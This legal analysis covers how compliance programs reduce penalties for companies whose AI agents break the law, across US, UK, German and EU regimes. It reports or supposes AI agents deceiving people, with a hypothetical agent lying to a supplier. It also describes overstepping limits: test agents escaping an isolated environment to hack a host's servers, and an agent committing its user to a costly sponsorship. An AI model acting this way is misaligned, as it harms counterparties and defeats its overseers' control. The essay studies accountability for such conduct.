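# Reducing penalties for companies whose compliance programs control their AI agents

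## Compliance credit and the liability of companies that deploy AI agents

A compliance program is a company's system for preventing, detecting and correcting violations of law. It usually includes written rules, staff training, approval limits, audits and someone with the power to investigate. Many legal systems treat a company more leniently after an offense if it had an effective program beforehand. A judge may lower the fine, a prosecutor may decide not to charge, or the company may have a full defense. These benefits are called compliance credit. In the United States, compliance credit became a fixed part of sentencing in 1991, when the Sentencing Guidelines for organizations began reducing fines for convicted companies that had effective programs.

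Legislators and prosecutors designed this arrangement for companies whose work is done by people. Companies now also give work to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools, for example to send email, move money or change files. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares earlier language models, which produce content on request, to copilots, and agents, which act toward a goal with little human oversight, to autopilots. When an agent breaks a rule, there may be no employee who chose, approved or even noticed the act. It is an open question whether the company should then get credit for having supervised its agent well, and what good supervision would require.

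A hypothetical wholesaler of kitchen goods uses an AI agent to buy stock overnight. The agent negotiates prices, emails suppliers and places orders, and a purchasing manager reads a summary in the morning. One night the agent falsely tells a pan maker that the wholesaler has just signed a hotel chain as a customer and will need much larger volumes. The supplier grants its bulk price, and the agent places the order at 3 a.m., leaving the supplier $40,000 worse off than at its normal price. Nobody at the wholesaler told the agent to lie. The wholesaler is the deployer, the company that uses the agent in its business, as distinct from the developer that built the model.

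In the simplest version of the bargain, the company pays for controls in advance and the state promises a lower penalty if a violation happens anyway. For the wholesaler, the controls might be checks on the agent's emails, a stored record of what it did and who approved it, and a rule that sends suspicious messages to a manager who can stop an order. If the fine for the hotel-chain lie would have been $500,000, a 60 percent credit reduces it to $200,000. The state gives up $300,000 and, if the bargain works, gets fewer lies and hears sooner about those that still occur. This assumes the company would otherwise be fined, which is not certain when an AI agent did the harm.

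### What the wholesaler can be penalized for

Criminal law holds companies liable mainly for what their staff do. Under the American doctrine of respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The doctrine began in civil law. The Supreme Court extended it to crime in 1909 in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*, a case about illegal rebates to shippers (Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026).

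If a human buyer had written the email about the hotel chain, the case against the wholesaler would be fairly ordinary. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, which the buyer would have had. Because the buyer would have been doing their job and trying to save the wholesaler money, the law would attribute both the act and the intent to the wholesaler. A company policy against lying would not by itself be a defense.

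If an AI agent replaces the buyer, half of that attribution fails. The agent sent the email, but it is not a legal person, a prosecutor cannot charge it, and the law recognizes no intent in it that could pass to the company. A prosecutor might argue that the wholesaler used the agent as an instrument, as a fraudster might use an unsuspecting messenger, but this works only if a person behind the agent meant to deceive. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, raised the same difficulty at a US Senate hearing on AI agents. He considers agents' conduct hard to pursue under current law, especially in computer crimes that no human intended, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). The difficulty does not arise for some regulatory crimes, such as shipping adulterated food, which require no guilty mind.

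Staff may also know what an agent is doing without having chosen it. Suppose the purchasing manager notices that the agent invents customers, sees margins improve, and lets it run. From then on, a prosecutor can argue that the manager, and through the manager the wholesaler, adopted the lies. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, US courts also often treat a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who turns off the morning summary after two suppliers complain could meet that test, though one who never thought about the matter probably would not.

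A general instruction proves little about what the user knew. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches further agents, which copy protected material on a large scale. The request was lawful and broad, so it is no evidence that the user knew about the copying or avoided finding out. The wholesaler that tells its agent to "get the best price" is in much the same position. Monitoring can count against a company, however, because it creates knowledge. A wholesaler that reads its agent's emails may end up with a warning in its files that nobody acted on, which it would not have if it had read nothing.

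To prove negligence, the supplier would have to show that the wholesaler failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused a foreseeable loss. It would not have to prove intent or knowledge. The best-known ruling on a company's automated statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims. The chatbot on Air Canada's website had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterward. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and found negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$812,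 including interest and fees.

The decision binds no other court, and a chatbot that answers questions is much simpler than an agent that places orders. But the case is similar to the wholesaler's, in that a company let software deal with an outsider, who relied on a false statement and lost money.

Foreseeability is harder to establish for agents than it was in the Air Canada case. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) points out that a user cannot predict the path an agent will take from a loose instruction, and a developer cannot predict which error a model will make. If nobody could foresee the particular harm, a court that calls it foreseeable is applying a fiction after the fact. One answer is to ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Nobody could have predicted the hotel chain, but a careful buyer might well foresee that an agent with orders to cut prices will eventually make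 a false claim. Yao accepts this as a basis for a duty of care but doubts that it settles how to divide the blame between user and developer. This broader test seems likely to gain acceptance as incidents accumulate. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that companies using advanced agents will increasingly have to show reasonable protective measures.

Other civil rules do not depend on intent. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can bind its user to a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. A supplier that agreed to a deal because of a material false statement can often undo it, even if the statement was made innocently. In consumer protection cases, the Federal Trade Commission does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive. That rule would matter more if the wholesaler's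 agent sold pans to households.

Data protection law is even stricter about who is responsible for an agent. Suppose the wholesaler operates in Britain and its agent also searches the web for the supplier's sales manager, to judge how hard to press. The agent is processing personal information, and the wholesaler is accountable for that to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data regulator. *Data protection and privacy risks*, in the ICO's January 2026 report on agents, rejects the idea that agents are legal entities and leaves responsibility with the organizations that use them. It concedes that deployers lack full control over how an agent behaves, but they do control whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. Many products also let them set limits, for example by allowing purchases up to a certain sum and requiring permission above it.

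On October 8, 2026, the regulator's director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, repeated the point more bluntly, saying that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO had by then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about tests and deployments, some of which reportedly involved agents bypassing protections. Yao notes that California's AB 316 similarly bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading the system's autonomy as a standalone defense. Under the statute, the plaintiff must still prove a breach of some duty.

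### The Hugging Face incident

Several of these routes became relevant at once in the summer of 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others. Boone (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the system acted on its own, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, puts the number of agents at about 700, while 葉 puts it at about 1,200. Because OpenAI both built and ran the agents, the case does not raise the question of how to divide responsibility between a developer and a separate deployer.

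According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27 to suspicious activity by its agents, and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI can cite the alert as evidence that it was watching, but a plaintiff can use it to argue that the company knew something was wrong. For compliance credit, the decision not to stop the test matters at least as much as the alert, because a compliance program is supposed to stop trouble as well as detect it.

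California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The claims that Boone reports avoid the problem of the agents' intent. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance and that its safety promises were deceptive, and he asks the court to order changes and make the company give up profits from those practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he also called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed poor security. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. It also listed its steps since the incident, including strengthening safeguards and publishing technical and independent reports. Such steps can count in a company's favor when authorities decide how to treat it, but they are weak evidence about the program it had before the breach, which is the usual subject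 of compliance credit.

Lawyers disagree about how far existing law reaches. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, suggests that it may offer no clear-cut answer. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported that Anthropic, another leading developer, has itself warned that liability for autonomous AI is unsettled. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, think the uncertainty comes partly from vocabulary. They say talk of "rogue" agents draws investigators' attention to the model's behavior and away from management's decisions about the setting in which it ran, which helps the company build its defense. In the wholesaler's case, investigators may not find out why the agent invented a hotel chain, but someone at the company can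 explain why it could send binding offers at three in the morning without review.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed to close the gap for hacking. Their bill would make both the operators and the developers of hacking agents criminally and civilly liable, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). On 葉's account, an operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent recklessly cause hacking damage, while a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking. The quality of a developer's safeguards would therefore help decide whether it is liable at all. A deployer like the wholesaler would fall under the knowledge test, which gives it less reason to check what its agent does. The bill would also not cover a lie to a supplier, because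 it amends the federal computer-crime statute.

### Scholarly proposals for filling the gap

Kolt starts from the economics of delegation, which studies what goes wrong when one party acts for another, and the common law of agency, which contains rules for the same situation. The legal doctrine fits software imperfectly because the standard American definition of agency, which Kolt quotes, requires the agent to consent to the relationship, and software cannot give legal consent. Kolt therefore uses the doctrine as a source of principles, and it identifies the wholesaler's problems fairly well. There is a problem of information, because the agent has processed every message while the manager sees a summary. There is also a problem of authority, since "Get the best price" does not define which tactics are allowed. Kolt adds loyalty and delegation, and delegation becomes pressing once an agent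 can hand parts of its task to other agents.

Kolt is less hopeful, arguing that the incentives, monitoring and enforcement employers use with human agents may all fail for AI systems that make decisions people cannot interpret and work at great speed and scale. This objection matters for compliance credit because a deployer would mostly be asking the state to reward its monitoring. If monitoring works poorly, reducing penalties for it would achieve little, even if the company carried it out sincerely. Kolt proposes new technical and legal infrastructure built around inclusivity, visibility and liability.

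Yao instead sorts cases into three types by how the agent's actions relate to the user's plan. In the first, the human controls each step and the software is a tool, so ordinary product law applies. In the second, which Yao calls collaborative planning, one side sets the goal and the other works out or carries out the steps. In the third, autonomous drift, the agent changes its own subgoals or takes steps without checking back. The *New York Times* reported a real case in March 2026 that resembles the wholesaler example. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that the agent's instructions covered seeking access to the event but not agreeing to the sponsorship.

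Yao applies a distinction from employment law to drift. An employer remains liable when a worker makes a small detour from the job, but usually not when the worker leaves on a personal errand, called a "frolic". The wholesaler would find it hard to call the hotel-chain email a frolic, because the lie served the task the wholesaler had set. Yao would settle such questions from the interaction log, the record of instructions and actions, which can show where the agent left the authorized task.

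Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard with four parts. The agent should check its steps against the limits on its task (constraint verification), make clear how well founded its statements are (epistemic transparency), confirm important steps with the user while it works (runtime grounding), and leave a record that investigators can use (forensic logging). An agent that met the standard would probably have stopped before inventing a customer. But the standard defines the duty of developers. A deployer could buy a compliant agent and then switch off the confirmations because they slow down the night's orders, so something would still have to govern the deployer's choices.

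Mukherjee and Chang's proposal, operational agency, comes closest to supplying the missing mental state. Courts would examine three observable features of a system: its goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its predictive processing as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. The system would gain no rights or duties, and the findings would serve as evidence about the people and companies that shaped it. Courts would use a causal graph to divide responsibility among developers, fine-tuners (who adapt a model for a particular use), deployers and users. In the wholesaler's case, a court might ask whether the agent's planning used the false claim as a means to get the discount, whether the agent predicted that the supplier would rely on the claim, and what checks were in place between drafting the message and sending it.

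Mukherjee and Chang find a precedent in Roman law. A slave was not a legal person but could trade with a fund that the master provided. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered and otherwise liable only up to the value of the fund. A modern spending limit could play a similar role, though it would do little for a supplier whose loss exceeds the limit. The framework is more persuasive in civil cases than in criminal ones. Its five case studies come from tort, civil rights, constitutional law and antitrust. In a fraud prosecution, the state must prove that some person meant to deceive, and evidence that software pursued a goal does not prove that. Safety architecture is the most useful of the three features for compliance credit because it lets the court examine controls that the deployer chose and can document.

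### What the credit is worth

Credit can be worth no more than the liability it reduces. If *p* is the chance that the authorities find and penalize a violation, *F* the penalty and *c* the share that credit removes, the expected value of the credit is *p* × *F* × *c*. If the wholesaler faces a 5 percent chance of a penalty in a given year, the 60 percent reduction in the $500,000 fine is worth $15,000 a year. That would not cover monitoring that costs $50,000, although the wholesaler may have other reasons to monitor, such as keeping its suppliers. If fraud requires human intent and nobody had that intent, *p* is close to zero for that offense, and so is the value of the credit. The US Justice Department already directs prosecutors to ask how a company curbs the unintended consequences of its technology, but the answer can earn leniency only if the company faces a charge.

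The value of compliance credit also depends on who receives the money. The supplier's $40,000 is compensation, so discounting it to reward the wholesaler's good behavior would leave the supplier bearing part of the loss. In a negligence claim, a separate credit would add little, because the dispute is over whether the company took reasonable care, and a good program may already defeat liability. Credit is better suited to regulatory fines for breaches that require no intent. The company is clearly liable, and because the fine goes to the state, the regulator can reduce it without taking anything from the person harmed. Applying the credit to an agent's frauds would first require changing the law so that the wholesaler could be penalized for failing to control its agent even when no employee meant to deceive anyone.

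## How existing regimes turn a compliance program into a lower penalty

American law gives companies credit for compliance programs both when prosecutors decide on charges and when judges set fines. Britain has created crimes to which a compliance program can be a defense. Competition authorities disagree about whether a company should get any credit for a program that failed to stop a cartel.

### The American sentencing formula

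The idea of rewarding a company for an existing compliance program came fairly late. In June 1986 the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines for federal judges, held a hearing on penalties for organizations. Witnesses mentioned compliance programs only as something a court might impose during probation. According to Jackson and Grilli's *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, nobody suggested that having one beforehand should reduce the punishment. The organizational guidelines that took effect in November 1991 included such a reduction. In 2004 the Commission moved the criteria for an effective program from the commentary into their own guideline, §8B2.1. Judges must still calculate the guideline fine, but since a 2005 Supreme Court decision they may impose a different one.

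Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), the court orders restitution to the victim where it can, and whatever the company pays goes to restitution before the fine. If a court convicted the wholesaler over the hotel-chain lie, credit for its compliance program would therefore not reduce the supplier's $40,000.

The judge then sets a base fine equal to the largest of three amounts: the company's gain; the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly; and a figure from a table that rises with the seriousness of the offense. A loss caused by an AI agent would not count if nobody at the company had been at least reckless in causing it, although the company's gain still would.

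The judge then calculates the culpability score, which starts at 5 points. The judge adds points if senior staff took part in the offense or tolerated it, or if the company has a recent history of similar misconduct, violated a court order, or obstructed the investigation. Having an effective compliance program at the time of the offense takes off 3 points. Self-reporting takes off 5 if the company reports promptly, before any imminent threat of disclosure or investigation, cooperates fully, and accepts responsibility. Cooperating and accepting responsibility without self-reporting takes off 2, and accepting responsibility alone takes off 1.

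The score determines a minimum and a maximum multiplier for the base fine, and the judge chooses a fine between the two results. The judge then adds any gain the company has not paid back. For a company with a base fine of $10 million and no added points, the possibilities are as follows.

| Credit received | Culpability score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1.00 to 2.00 | $10–20 million |
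| Program only | 2 | 0.40 to 0.80 | $4–8 million |
| Self-reporting only | 0 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $0.5–2 million |
| Program and self-reporting | −3 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $0.5–2 million |

These figures hold under the current rules. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised the amounts in the table of base fines for inflation, effective November 1, 2026, so $10 million now corresponds to offense level 27 instead of 28. Judges use the old table for offenses committed before that date. The credit has the same effect on a $10 million base fine under either table.

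The 60 percent credit in the wholesaler's example is the reduction from the first row to the second. The percentage depends on the starting score. A company that starts at 8 because of aggravating factors would fall to 5, and its minimum fine would drop from $16 million to $10 million. It would also save $6 million, but that is only 37.5 percent of its original minimum fine.

The last two rows have the same range because the multipliers stop falling at a score of zero. A company with no aggravating points that earns the full self-reporting credit gains almost nothing more from its program, although the judge may consider a score below zero when choosing a fine within the range. For such a company, the program is valuable mainly because it can find the offense early enough to report it. With an AI agent, detection and escalation therefore matter more than a well-written policy.

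### What counts as an effective program

Section 8B2.1 sets seven minimum requirements:

1. The company has standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime.
2. The board understands and oversees the program, a senior person is responsible for it, and whoever runs it day to day has adequate resources, authority and direct access to the board.
3. The company makes reasonable efforts to keep people with a record of illegal or similar conduct out of positions with substantial authority.
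4. It trains its directors and staff and, where appropriate, its agents.
5. It monitors and audits for crime, evaluates the program periodically, and offers a way to report suspicions without fear of retaliation.
6. It enforces the program consistently, through incentives and discipline.
7. After detecting a crime, it responds appropriately and acts to prevent a repetition.

The company must also reassess its risks periodically and adjust the program to them. For example, the commentary says that a company whose salespeople have freedom in how they describe a product needs procedures to prevent and detect fraud. By the same reasoning, a wholesaler whose AI agent has freedom in how it describes the business to suppliers needs procedures against false claims.

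The program must be generally effective, but failing to stop the offense does not by itself prove that it wasn't. Ignoring accepted industry practice or applicable regulation counts against the company, and repeated similar misconduct raises doubts about the program. A small company's program can be less formal. Its managers might train staff in ordinary meetings and monitor them by walking around, though walking around would reveal little about an agent that places orders overnight.

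Some of the requirements do not fit software. A company cannot discipline an agent in the usual sense, because an agent has no career to protect, and it would have to configure and test agents where it would train employees. Most of the requirements, however, concern what the company's people do. A board can oversee how the company uses agents, and a named manager can be responsible for them.

### How a company loses the credit

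A company with a good program can lose the three-point reduction under two rules. One applies if the company learns of an offense and unreasonably delays reporting it to the authorities. The company may take a reasonable time to investigate first, and it need not report if it reasonably concludes that no offense occurred.

The other concerns senior people. The company generally loses the credit if a member of its top management, or a person responsible for the compliance program, participated in the offense, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it. If the person had substantial authority but was not in top management, the judge presumes that the program was ineffective unless the company shows otherwise. If a company has fewer than 200 employees, involvement by its top managers also creates only this presumption.

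A company can avoid both the bar and the presumption only if the people who run the program report directly to the board, the program found the offense before outsiders did or were likely to, the company promptly told the authorities, and nobody who runs the program was involved in the offense.

The wholesaler's purchasing manager could well trigger the presumption. The guidelines list a person with authority to negotiate prices or approve significant contracts as an example of substantial authority. Willful ignorance, as the guidelines define it, is also easier to establish than willful blindness, which requires deliberate steps to avoid the truth. The manager need only have known of circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to investigate and failed to do so. Two complaints from suppliers about invented customers might be enough, even if the manager never turned off the morning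 summary.

An AI agent cannot trigger either rule because both apply to an "individual", and the guidelines define an agent as an individual authorized to act for the organization. If the wholesaler replaces its purchasing manager with software that has the same freedom to negotiate, it removes a person whose misconduct could have disqualified it from the credit. The requirement to keep people with a bad record out of powerful positions also stops applying to that job. §8B2.1 doesn't expressly require a company to check whether a model has a history of deceiving people before letting it negotiate, although a judge might ask about this under the general duty to assess risk.

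The formula also excludes many of the offenses for which a company could most easily be liable without any human intending harm. It covers fraud, bribery, money laundering and price-fixing, among others, but not environmental crimes or most food and drug violations. For those, judges apply general sentencing statutes, which give a compliance program no fixed value. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* reports that courts sentenced 110 organizations in fiscal year 2025. They used the formula for only 36, one of which had an effective program.

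### What American prosecutors consider

Many corporate cases never reach a sentencing judge, because prosecutors settle with the company or decline to charge it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), written for its Criminal Division, is the main guide to how prosecutors assess a program. They ask whether the program is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. The answers help them decide what form a case should take, how large any penalty should be and what the company must do afterward.

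Prosecutors assess the program both as it was at the time of the offense and as it is when they decide on charges. They may credit a program that concentrates on high-risk transactions even if it missed a violation. The guide describes its many sample questions as neither a checklist nor a formula, and it doesn't assign them weights. A company can therefore only guess how much an effective program would influence a prosecutor, though it can work out how much the program would help at sentencing.

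The September 2024 version added questions about AI, whether used in the ordinary business or in the compliance program itself. Prosecutors ask how the company assesses AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law, and whether it manages this risk together with its other business risks. They ask whether controls confirm that the technology is reliable, lawful and used only for its intended purpose. They also ask who is accountable for its use, how the company trains its staff, and what standard of human decision-making it measures the AI against.

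For the wholesaler, the human standard might be how often its own buyers used to exaggerate to suppliers, which few companies are likely to have recorded. The agent might lie in only one negotiation out of 500, where the buyers lied in one out of 50, but still tell more lies in total because it conducts a hundred times as many negotiations. The guidance does not specify whether the rate or the total matters.

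On March 10, 2026, the department adopted a separate Corporate Enforcement Policy that determines when a company can avoid charges. It applies to all the department's criminal prosecutors except those in the Antitrust Division. According to Kelley Drye's *DOJ Releases First Ever Department Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), a company qualifies for a declination when there are no aggravating circumstances and the company has reported its misconduct to the department, cooperated fully and remedied the misconduct in good time. Reporting only to a regulator does not count as self-reporting.

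None of these conditions requires the company to have had a program before the offense. The wholesaler could have let its agent run unchecked for a year, discovered the lies by luck, reported them, built proper controls and still received the best outcome available, because prosecutors treat building or improving a program as part of remedying the misconduct. The policy mostly rewards what a company does after the offense, and earlier monitoring helps mainly by finding misconduct the company can report.

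Mondaq's *DOJ Issues Department Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes two further provisions. A company that cooperates and remedies the misconduct but narrowly fails to qualify, for example because it reported too late, counts as a "near miss" and may still get a milder resolution than an ordinary prosecution. A company that first learns of a problem from an internal whistleblower can still get credit for self-reporting if it goes to the department as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days. It is less clear how prosecutors would treat an alert from monitoring software, which is not a whistleblower's report. But a company that left an alert unread for six months would have trouble showing that its disclosure was prompt.

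The aggravating circumstances include the seriousness of the offense, how widespread it was in the company, and earlier similar conduct. It is harder to judge how widespread an offense was when an AI agent is involved. A single fault could lead an agent to repeat the same false statement to 300 suppliers in a night, whereas a dishonest human buyer might mislead a few in a month. A prosecutor could treat the agent's statements as 300 frauds or as one faulty control, and that choice might decide whether the company avoids charges.

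The National Fraud Enforcement Division, which the White House established in April 2026, follows the same policy. Assistant Attorney General Colin McDonald set out the division's priorities in an August memo (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026), which Sidley's *DOJ’s National Fraud Enforcement Division Issues Inaugural Memorandum* (2026) describes. The memo provides for corporate enforcement experts and a team of data scientists, who could help in a case that depends on an agent's records. A later memo repeated the instruction that the division's prosecutors follow the department's general corporate policies, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*.

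The division's choice of cases also affects what credit is worth. Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities* reports that prosecutors "must place great weight" on factors such as harm to government programs, threats to national security and immigration offenses. A lie to a pan maker involves none of these, so the wholesaler's chance of facing a federal charge would be small even if a human buyer had told the lie. But *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (Appel, 2026) reports that the division plans to encourage tips about business fraud, which should make some hidden offenses easier to find.

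The department has since issued guidance specifically for companies that develop, deploy or use what it now calls super intelligence, according to Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026).

### Britain's full defense

The UK Bribery Act 2010 gives a compliance program far more legal force. Under section 7, a company commits a "failure-to-prevent" offense if a person associated with it bribes someone to win or keep business for the company, and prosecutors do not have to show that any manager knew. The company has a complete defense if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent such bribery. Government guidance organizes these procedures around six principles: proportionality, commitment from the top, risk assessment, checks on business partners, communication and training, and monitoring and review.

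Skansen Interiors, a London office refurbisher with about 30 employees, was the first company to put this defense to a jury. Its managing director had agreed to bribe a project manager at a property firm to win contracts worth about £6 million. A new chief executive discovered the payments, blocked the last one, dismissed those responsible and reported the bribery to the authorities. Prosecutors charged the company anyway, although it had stopped trading by then.

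In *R v Skansen Interiors Limited* (2018), the company argued that a small firm in a single open-plan office did not need elaborate procedures. It had general policies on honesty, its contracts prohibited bribery, and several people had to approve payments. It also said that its controls had stopped the final bribe. But it had no specific anti-bribery policy and little record of what it had done to make staff aware of the Bribery Act. The jury convicted Skansen, but the judge gave it an absolute discharge, which means no punishment, because it had no assets left.

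A jury gives no reasons, so the verdict does not establish how much a small company must do, but it shows how harsh an all-or-nothing test can be. Under the American formula, prompt reporting and cooperation could have removed most of Skansen's fine even if its compliance program earned no credit. A British court can still give a company some credit at sentencing for inadequate procedures. Prosecutors may also offer a cooperative company a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the charge while the company meets certain conditions. In Skansen's case, prosecutors thought an agreement was pointless because the company no longer did business.

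Parliament extended this model to fraud in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. The offense has been in force since September 1, 2025. It applies only to large organizations, those that meet at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. A company is guilty if an associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the company or, in some cases, its clients. The company has a defense if its prevention procedures were reasonable in the circumstances, or if it was reasonable to have none.

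A British version of the wholesaler, with 300 employees and £40 million in turnover, would be large enough. If a human buyer invented the hotel chain to get a discount, the company would have to prove that its procedures were reasonable or face an unlimited fine.

### Whether an AI agent can be an associated person

As the law stands, an AI agent is almost certainly not an associated person under either Act. Both Acts define the term broadly, as someone who performs services for the company or on its behalf, whatever their formal role. An AI agent that negotiates with suppliers does perform a service in the everyday sense, but the definition covers only a "person". In British statutes, that word includes companies and other bodies as well as human beings, but it does not include software.

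Even if a court read the word more broadly, the prosecution would still have to prove that the associated person committed the underlying crime, and fraud by false representation requires dishonesty and an intent to make a gain or cause a loss. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can commit fraud by submitting a false statement to an automated system, but the Act does not provide for an automated system that makes the false statement itself.

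Prosecutors would therefore look for a human offender, such as a purchasing manager who knowingly let the lies continue. If they found one, the company would need its defense. An outside firm that runs the agent for the wholesaler could also be an associated person, since companies qualify, but prosecutors would have to prove that the firm committed fraud, normally through someone who worked there. If everyone was merely careless, there was no fraud, so the company would not be liable for failing to prevent one.

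The British model is nevertheless close to what a legislature would need to penalize poor control of AI agents. It already makes the company liable even if no manager is guilty, and it makes the company's procedures the central issue at trial. Parliament would have to replace the requirement that a person committed fraud with a description of the agent's outward conduct, such as making a false statement that causes someone a loss. That is a large change, because the human offender's dishonesty currently separates fraud from an honest mistake. Without that requirement, a company could face a criminal charge because its agent misread a stock list, unless it could prove that its controls were reasonable.

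### Why competition authorities disagree

The debate over whether a failed compliance program should reduce a penalty is clearest in competition law. The European Commission, which can fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover, gives no reduction for a failed program, although it did in the 1980s. In 1988 it treated British Sugar's new compliance program as a mitigating factor in a case about abuse of market power. Ten years later it fined British Sugar for colluding on prices and counted that program against the company.

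The Commission has since held that a company already benefits from a compliance program that works, because it either avoids an infringement or finds one early enough to come forward first and receive full immunity under the leniency policy. If the company does neither, the Commission considers the program a failure and sees no reason to reward it. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that the Commission does not have to reduce a fine for a company's later efforts to prevent new infringements, since those efforts do not change the fact that the old one happened.

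Wouter Wils, then a hearing officer at the Commission, defended this position in 2013. He argued that fines already give companies a reason to invest in whatever prevents infringements, and that a discount would encourage programs meant to impress the authority. Damien Geradin, a competition lawyer, replied that even a serious program cannot control every employee. Without a discount, the authority treats a company whose sales manager evaded real controls the same as a company that never tried to have any.

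Much of their disagreement depends on whether an authority can recognize a serious program from outside. A discount strengthens the incentive to build a serious program if the authority can recognize one, but otherwise it goes to whichever company presents its program best. Leniency avoids this problem because the authority only has to judge whether the company came forward in time.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can reduce a company's penalty by up to 10 percent. The company must show a clear commitment to compliance throughout the organization, starting at the top, and take suitable steps to assess and reduce its risks. The authority considers steps taken before or after the infringement. It offers the discount because it wants enforcement to produce lasting compliance as well as punishment. A company facing a £10 million penalty can save at most £1 million, so the discount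 alone would rarely pay for an expensive program. The cap also limits how much of the penalty is lost if the authority credits a bad program.

Germany now gives credit for compliance programs, although its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, long refused to do so for much the same reasons as the Commission. In 2017 the Federal Court of Justice, ruling in a case about corruption and tax, said that courts should consider a company's compliance system when setting a fine. In 2021 the legislature added this principle to competition law. German authorities now consider adequate and effective precautions taken before the infringement as well as improvements made afterward, but there is no fixed percentage reduction. The legislature wanted to give companies a reason to invest in prevention even though no system can exclude every violation.

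The US Antitrust Division also long refused to consider compliance programs when deciding on charges. The first member of a cartel to report it escaped prosecution, and the others normally had to plead guilty. Officials worried that giving credit for programs would weaken the incentive to report first. In July 2019 the division changed its policy, arguing that a company with a serious program deserves consideration even if another company reports first. Such a company may now receive a deferred prosecution agreement instead of a conviction. Prosecutors ask in particular whether the program helped the company detect and report the violation and whether senior managers took part in the violation. In November 2024 the division added questions about AI and pricing software.

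The American sentencing rules remain stricter for cartels than for other crimes. A special instruction keeps each multiplier at 0.75 or higher. For a company with a $10 million base fine and a score of 5, program credit reduces the range from $10–20 million to $7.5–8 million, compared with $4–8 million for other crimes.

European competition law could reach an AI agent's conduct more easily than criminal fraud law can, because the Commission may fine a company for negligence as well as intent. The Commission would still have to prove an infringement, such as coordination with a competitor. But if a company carelessly let its pricing agent coordinate with a rival's, it could be fined even if no employee was guilty. The Commission would not reduce the fine because the company had monitored the agent, though the company could receive immunity if monitoring allowed it to be the first to report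 the coordination.

### How the designs compare

| Regime | Who has to show that the program was good | Which date matters | Form of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sentencing | The company | The offense | Three points or none, within a graded fine |
| US charging policy | No formal burden; the company tries to persuade prosecutors | The offense and the charging decision | Graded, from no charge to a smaller penalty |
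| UK failure-to-prevent offenses | The company, on the balance of probabilities | The offense | Acquittal or conviction |
| UK competition fines | The company | Before or after the infringement | Up to 10 percent off |
| German competition fines | No formal burden; the authority considers the evidence | Before and after the infringement | Graded, with no fixed rate |
| European Commission fines | Not applicable | Not applicable | None |

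It makes sense for the company to carry the burden of proof in cases about AI agents, because it controls the records and chose the settings. A supplier or prosecutor cannot easily find out what checks stood between the agent's draft and the sent email. The burden is heavier for small firms such as Skansen, which had little on paper to support its account. A company that wants a defense has to keep evidence from the start, before it knows which of the agent's actions a court will examine.

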